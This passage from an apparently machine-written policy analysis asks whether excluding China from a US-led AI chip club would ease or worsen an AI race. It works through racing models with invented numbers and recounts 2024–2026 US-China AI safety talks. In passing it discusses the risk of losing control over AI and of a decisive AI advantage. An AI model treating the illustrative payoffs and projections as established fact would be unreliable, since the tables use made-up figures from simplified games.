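The hypothetical large power in the diamond comparison values access at $100 billion a year and would pay $40 billion a year to comply. It joins if exclusion would cost it more than $40 billion a year, which happens if it can replace less than 60% of the value of that access. If it can replace 29%, as in Rhodium Group's slow-production case, exclusion costs it $71 billion and it joins. If it can replace 60%, as in the fast-production case, joining and staying out both cost $40 billion, so it has no reason to prefer either. If Huang is right and it can replace 100%, it stays out.

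A government would also look beyond the present year. Suppose the large power expects its replacement share to be 30% in 2027 and to rise by ten percentage points a year, reaching 90% in 2033. Exclusion would cost it $70 billion in 2027, and that annual cost would fall by $10 billion a year to reach $10 billion in 2033. The seven-year total would be $280 billion, the same as the cost of complying. A government that planned only as far as 2030 would join, because staying out would cost it $220 billion and complying would cost $160 billion. One that planned as far as 2035 would stay out. China's leaders have backed their chip industry through years of poor returns, which suggests that they are closer to the government with the longer horizon.

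The value of access could grow at the same time. If it doubled to $200 billion by 2030 while the replacement share rose from 30% to 60%, exclusion would cost $80 billion, up from $70 billion at the start. The club could therefore keep its leverage even as China replaced more of the lost chips, if the value of AI grew fast enough. Complying might also cost more, because a limit on training runs would rule out more profitable systems.

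Joining could also slow the growth of China's replacement share, since Nvidia would win back customers who now have to buy from Huawei. Beijing would see that loss of independence as a drawback of complying. It could join and still tell Chinese companies to buy most of their chips at home, but membership would then be worth less to it.

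## How exclusion would change the AI race

Even if exclusion never persuaded China to comply, it would affect how carefully both countries built more capable AI. Supporters expect it to ease the AI race, and critics expect it to make the race worse. A race here means that rivals give up safety to gain speed, so two countries that build AI quickly but test it properly are competing but not racing.

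Exclusion would probably widen the American lead by leaving Chinese labs short of chips. It could also make the two governments more hostile to each other, so each would mind more if the other won. China would have little reason to let inspectors in, so each side would know less about the other. The United States might feel pressed to use its advantage before China learned to make better chips, and China might feel pressed to act before it fell too far behind.

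### A model with two teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c and chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest c − s wins. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s and otherwise works.

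A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI works and 0 if anyone causes a disaster. If a rival's AI works, the team gets 1 − e, where e is the enmity between the two teams. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams that know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader wins with safety level s, the laggard can expect (1 − e)s. To win instead, the laggard has to make up the gap by skipping precautions, which brings its own safety level down to just under s − Δ. Winning is then worth about s − Δ to it. The laggard has no reason to overtake as long as

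s − Δ ≤ (1 − e)s, which simplifies to s ≤ Δ/e.

The leader chooses the most safety it can have without losing the race, which is s = Δ/e, or complete safety if Δ is larger than e. This is a Nash equilibrium because neither team can do better by changing its choice alone. The chance of disaster is 1 − Δ/e, or zero if Δ is larger than e.

### When a wider lead lowers the risk

In this model, a wider lead makes the race safer and more enmity makes it more dangerous. Exclusion might increase both the lead and the enmity. The table uses invented numbers in which exclusion widens the lead from 0.2 to 0.3, and its rows differ in how much enmity exclusion causes.

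| Case | Lead (Δ) | Enmity (e) | Leader's safety level | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before exclusion | 0.2 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 60% |
| Enmity stays the same | 0.3 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 40% |
| Enmity rises by 20% | 0.3 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 50% |
| Enmity rises by 50% | 0.3 | 0.75 | 0.40 | 60% |
| Enmity rises by 80% | 0.3 | 0.90 | 0.33 | 67% |

The lead grows by 50%, so the risk falls if enmity grows by less than 50% and rises if enmity grows by more.

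The rivals' initial hostility also matters, because enmity can't exceed 1 in the model. If it started at 0.9, it could rise by only 11%, and almost any substantial widening of the lead would reduce the risk. The case for exclusion is therefore stronger if relations between Washington and Beijing can hardly get worse. But Armstrong and colleagues leave out rivals who would prefer a disaster to the other side winning, and nobody knows how to measure either enmity or the lead on the model's scale.

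With more than two teams, Δ is the gap between the top two. If two American companies are in front and a Chinese company is third, taking chips from the Chinese company does not change Δ. The American companies would still have to worry about each other, although each would presumably mind losing to the other less than losing to China.

### Capability and information

The model gives each team a random capability between 0 and μ. When μ is high, capability matters much more than corner-cutting in deciding who wins. Armstrong and colleagues compare teams that know nobody's capability, not even their own, with teams that know only their own and teams that know everyone's. Their formulas give these chances of disaster for two teams.

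| Importance of capability (μ) | Enmity (e) | Teams know nothing | Each knows its own | Each knows both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

In this model, the race is always safest when neither team knows its own or the other's capability. A team that knows only its own capability takes risks if it is weak, so the winner takes risks only when both teams are weak. When both capabilities are public, the winner takes risks whenever the other team is close behind, however strong they both are. At low enmity and low μ, though, public knowledge can be safer than private knowledge, as in the last row.

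### When the laggard gambles

In the first model, only the winner can cause a disaster, and the laggard is dangerous because it makes the leader hurry. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) also let the laggard deploy a technology before learning how to make it safe. They find that a laggard holds back if it is only moderately hostile or not very capable. A very hostile laggard that is fairly close to the leader cuts corners on safety in the hope of winning. In that case, the danger to everyone falls if the laggard catches up.

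A simplified version of this choice shows why a moderate lead may not be enough. Suppose that a laggard that waits is certain to lose safely, which is worth 1 − e to it. If it deploys now, it wins with probability w and causes a disaster with probability d. Otherwise the leader wins. With the payoffs from the first model, the laggard gambles if

e > d / (w + d).

Suppose d is 20% and the laggard's enmity is 0.6. If it has a 30% chance of winning, it gambles, because its enmity is above the threshold of 0.4. If exclusion cuts its chance to 5%, the threshold rises to 0.8 and it gives up. But if smuggling and domestic chips keep its chance at 15%, the threshold is 0.57, so it still gambles. Even with a 5% chance, it gambles if exclusion has raised its enmity to 0.9.

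*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) also reports that falling behind led to unsafe development in a simulated race. The experiment used artificial payoffs, so it is only modest evidence about governments, which answer to armies, companies and voters.

### Luck and what rivals know

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, generalise the first model by adding luck. The better-performing state usually wins, but how often depends on the race's "decisiveness", m. If k₁ and k₂ are the two states' capabilities minus their spending on safety, the first state wins with probability

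exp(mk₁) / [exp(mk₁) + exp(mk₂)].

With a performance lead of 0.3, a state wins 57% of the time when the race's decisiveness, m, is 1 and 95% of the time when m is 10. More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because a small cut in safety raises the chance of winning by more. Armstrong and colleagues' model is the extreme case in which the higher score always wins. In all three models, hostility makes a race more dangerous.

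According to Rhodium Group, the dispute over American chip controls is partly about whether AI that builds its own successors without human help would give the front-runner a decisive lead or have gradual effects. People who expect a decisive lead tend to want the tightest controls. If they are right about the lead, the models suggest that the race is also the more dangerous kind, so any hostility the controls cause would matter more.

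Emery-Xu and colleagues are less pessimistic than Armstrong and colleagues about rivals knowing each other's capabilities. They find that rivals compete less if they learn they are far apart, but cut safety drastically if they learn they are close. On balance, they find public knowledge of capabilities safer than private knowledge unless the race is highly decisive. During the Second World War, American fears of a German bomb helped push the Manhattan Project forward. Einstein later said that he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known Germany would fail to build one.

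Exclusion could lead American officials to overestimate China and rush unnecessarily. Estimates of China's total compute are already very uncertain, and China would have more reason to hide its chips if it were outside the club. Inspections could prevent this mistake if China was far behind, but they could make the race worse if they revealed that Chinese labs were close. The United States has several times as much compute as China, but the two countries' best models are only months apart, so it is hard to say which effect inspections would have.

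Emery-Xu and colleagues also find that a race is more dangerous when the eventual loser has more influence on safety. Each side then relies partly on the other's precautions and spends less on its own. A larger lead does little to solve this problem if the side that is behind can still build something dangerous. Chinese labs two years behind in 2030 might still have models much more capable than those of 2026.

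### Whether a lead buys time

The first model supports the argument that American labs would use a larger lead for safety work, because the leader in the model turns every increase in its lead into more safety. The leader does this because it would lose everything in a disaster and has no other worthwhile use for the lead. A real government might prefer to use the lead to get further ahead, especially if it expected the lead to shrink. China's replacement share could rise after 2028 as its memory and chip factories improve, which would give Washington a reason to hurry while it was still ahead.

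*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two firms that can each pause, race at full speed or do anything in between. In the model, the danger depends on how far the leading firm has outrun safety research, so slowing the laggard reduces the danger only if the leader slows down in response. Faster safety research, greater danger and more patient firms all make a slowdown easier to sustain. But even when safety research advances almost as fast as the firms can, racing remains an equilibrium, so both firms can still race if each expects the other to.

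In *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026), a lead buys no time at all. Country i's security is its own AI capability minus a multiple of its rival's:

Uᵢ = mᵢ − ψmⱼ.

Here ψ is greater than zero and measures the rivalry between the two countries. A country that pauses for safety while its rival continues loses security, so both cut safety to the minimum. Exclusion would lower mⱼ and make the United States more secure, but an extra unit of American capability would be worth just as much as before, so the United States would have no more reason to slow down when far ahead than when level. This result depends on leaving the harm from a disaster out of the formula, which is a strong assumption. The paper defends the omission by treating defeat by a rival as an immediate danger and loss of control as a future one.

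### The Manhattan Trap

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that racing for superintelligence defeats its own purpose. The usual case for racing assumes that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage and that states act rationally to survive. Katzke and Futerman accept both assumptions but conclude that a race would increase the risks of great-power war, loss of control over AI and damage to liberal democracy.

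War is the most direct risk. If China believed the United States was about to gain a decisive advantage, it would have a reason to strike first, even if it expected to suffer badly. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that a race would make a crisis in the Taiwan Strait more likely to become a war. A chip club would give Beijing one more grievance over Taiwan, because the island's factories make most of the chips the club would withhold. An AI that gave one country a decisive advantage could also threaten democracy there, since whoever controlled it would need little support from anyone else.

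Katzke and Futerman call the race a trust dilemma, where each side would rather hold back if it were confident that the other would too. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side prefers to race whatever the other does. The payoffs in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* show how the same race can be either. The table gives each player's expected payoff, rounded, for two probabilities that unsafe development makes the player lose everything.

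| Chance that unsafe development fails | Both safe | Unsafe against a safe rival | Safe against an unsafe rival | Both unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 59 | 85 | 5 | 48 |
| 70% | 59 | 36 | 5 | 20 |

At 30%, a player does better by cutting corners whatever its rival does, so this is a prisoner's dilemma. Between about 51% and 92%, it is a trust dilemma, in which a player does better by matching its rival. At 70%, for example, a player should choose safety if it thinks there is at least a 40% chance that its rival will do the same. Above about 92%, a player should develop safely even if its rival doesn't.

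Much of the disagreement about exclusion is therefore about how dangerous advanced AI is. A government that sees little risk of disaster will want to race even if it has good relations with its rival. If it sees a large risk, it may hold back as long as it trusts its rival enough, and exclusion could destroy that trust. These particular thresholds come from one artificial game, in which unsafe development does no direct harm to the other player.

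People who favour exclusion can reply that denying China chips is different from racing towards superintelligence, because the United States could in principle withhold chips and slow its own labs at the same time. The distinction is fair, and it would be more convincing if outside evaluators could confirm the slowdown. But Beijing can see the missing chips much more easily than it can see American restraint. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University sees a paradox in the competition: the harder each side seeks security through a technological advantage, the less secure both may become. Cai's remarks appear in *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, a May 2026 collection of Chinese experts' views.

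Another reply is that China would race whatever the United States did, so exclusion would not provoke it to race. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes this, arguing that one side's racing makes its opponents more likely to race and that people may overestimate the benefits of winning. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, argue that self-interest alone could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence. Both arguments hold only if governments take the risk of disaster seriously and believe they could catch a rival who cheated.

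*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) describes a possible compromise in which the leader shares some of its technical discoveries and the laggard gives up one dangerous kind of technology in return. The pact can enforce itself because either side can end it if the other cheats. But when the rewards for being ahead are high, it prevents a race only if the gap between the rivals is neither too small nor too large. One likely reason is that a laggard close behind would rather try to win, while a leader far ahead sees little need to share. A club that made the American lead very large could therefore make such a deal harder to reach.

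### What developers have done since 2022

American companies do not seem to have used their lead to slow down much. In September 2026, almost four years after the first broad chip controls, Amodei was still asking them to start slowing down. That month President Trump said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The argument for gaining time depends on someone using the lead to slow down, but the government was treating the lead as something to protect.

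Supporters of exclusion can answer that a lead of a few months was too short for companies to risk giving up any of it, and that stricter controls would make the lead long enough for them to take that risk. That may be right, but it is a prediction about controls that nobody has yet enforced.

Chinese developers rented chips, learned from American models' outputs and moved some work to Huawei's chips. Many also released their models' weights. This may partly be a response to the chip shortage, since other people can then run the models on their own chips. Open release has other attractions, such as winning users abroad.

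It is less clear whether the shortage made Chinese labs more reckless. Few of them had published safety evaluations by 2025, which is consistent with labs cutting corners because they were behind. But the Carnegie Endowment (2026) found that China had begun to invest more in AI safety since 2024, including at the Shanghai AI Lab, which suggests that falling behind does not always make a country less careful. However, government-backed research may be a poor guide to what commercial labs do before a release.

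### Talks on AI risk

The United States and China held their first formal talks on AI risk in May 2024, while US export controls on chips were in force. The American side brought technical experts to discuss the most extreme risks, but according to the Carnegie Endowment, China brought foreign-policy experts who wanted the controls lifted. Later that year they agreed on the importance of keeping nuclear weapons under human control, but they did not formally discuss AI risks again for two years.

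The 2024 meeting about AI safety gives some support to both sides of the argument about exclusion. China wanted chips enough to raise them there, so the chip controls gave Washington something to offer. But China's focus on the controls left less room to discuss the risks. The Carnegie Endowment thinks the United States should reject any deal that trades chips for safety commitments, as it did in 2024, but still sees reasons for talks.

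Trump and Xi agreed to restart the dialogue when they met in Beijing in May 2026. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the talks would aim to keep powerful models away from terrorists and other non-state actors. Trade negotiators now handle much of the subject, so analysts at Fudan University expected the talks to lean towards trade and export controls. The first session was held during a round of trade negotiations in September, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

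During Xi's visit to Washington later that month, the governments agreed to continue the dialogue and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that they also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications. Such channels address one danger of a hostile race, which is that one country could mistake another's malfunctioning AI for a deliberate attack.

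Trump and Xi met for an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, their third meeting of the year. The Commerce Department had issued its rule on rented chips three days earlier. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reported that Xi called for closer coordination on AI safety risks and for keeping AI under human control. Bessent said afterwards that the leaders had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

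The new controls evidently did not stop the leaders from talking. But none of these agreements limits how fast either country develops AI or requires either to admit inspectors. Bessent said before the meeting that he expected the two sides to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release. That would be useful, but each side could ignore the other's practices. Exclusion might end talks about binding limits, even though talks that don't require either country to slow its AI development could easily continue.

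### Why the effect of exclusion is hard to isolate

US export controls on AI chips to China began in October 2022, and OpenAI released ChatGPT less than two months later. ChatGPT gave companies everywhere a strong commercial reason to move faster, regardless of China's chip supply. Nobody can observe how American and Chinese labs would have behaved after ChatGPT without the controls.

Washington also tightened the controls partly because it feared that China was catching up. If hostility and stricter controls rise together, either may have caused the other, or another dispute, such as the one over Taiwan, may have caused both. It is also hard to separate the causes of the two-year gap in the talks and their resumption. The gap included a change of American president and a trade war, and the talks resumed as part of a wider effort to improve trade relations. Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal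 closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, reports that the leaders had also extended a trade truce until 10 January 2027, which gave both a reason to stay on good terms.

China has never faced an exclusion that it could end by meeting a safety standard. The existing controls are therefore some evidence of how China responds to a partial ban, but very little evidence of how it would respond to an offer of access in return for meeting a standard.

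The November 2026 rule might provide better evidence, because it suddenly cut off a large source of compute. If Chinese labs published enough about their testing, researchers could compare how long the labs tested models before and after the rule. Even then, the rule's effect might be hard to isolate, because Jensen Huang's resignation, the American midterm elections and the approaching end of the trade truce all fell within a few months of it.
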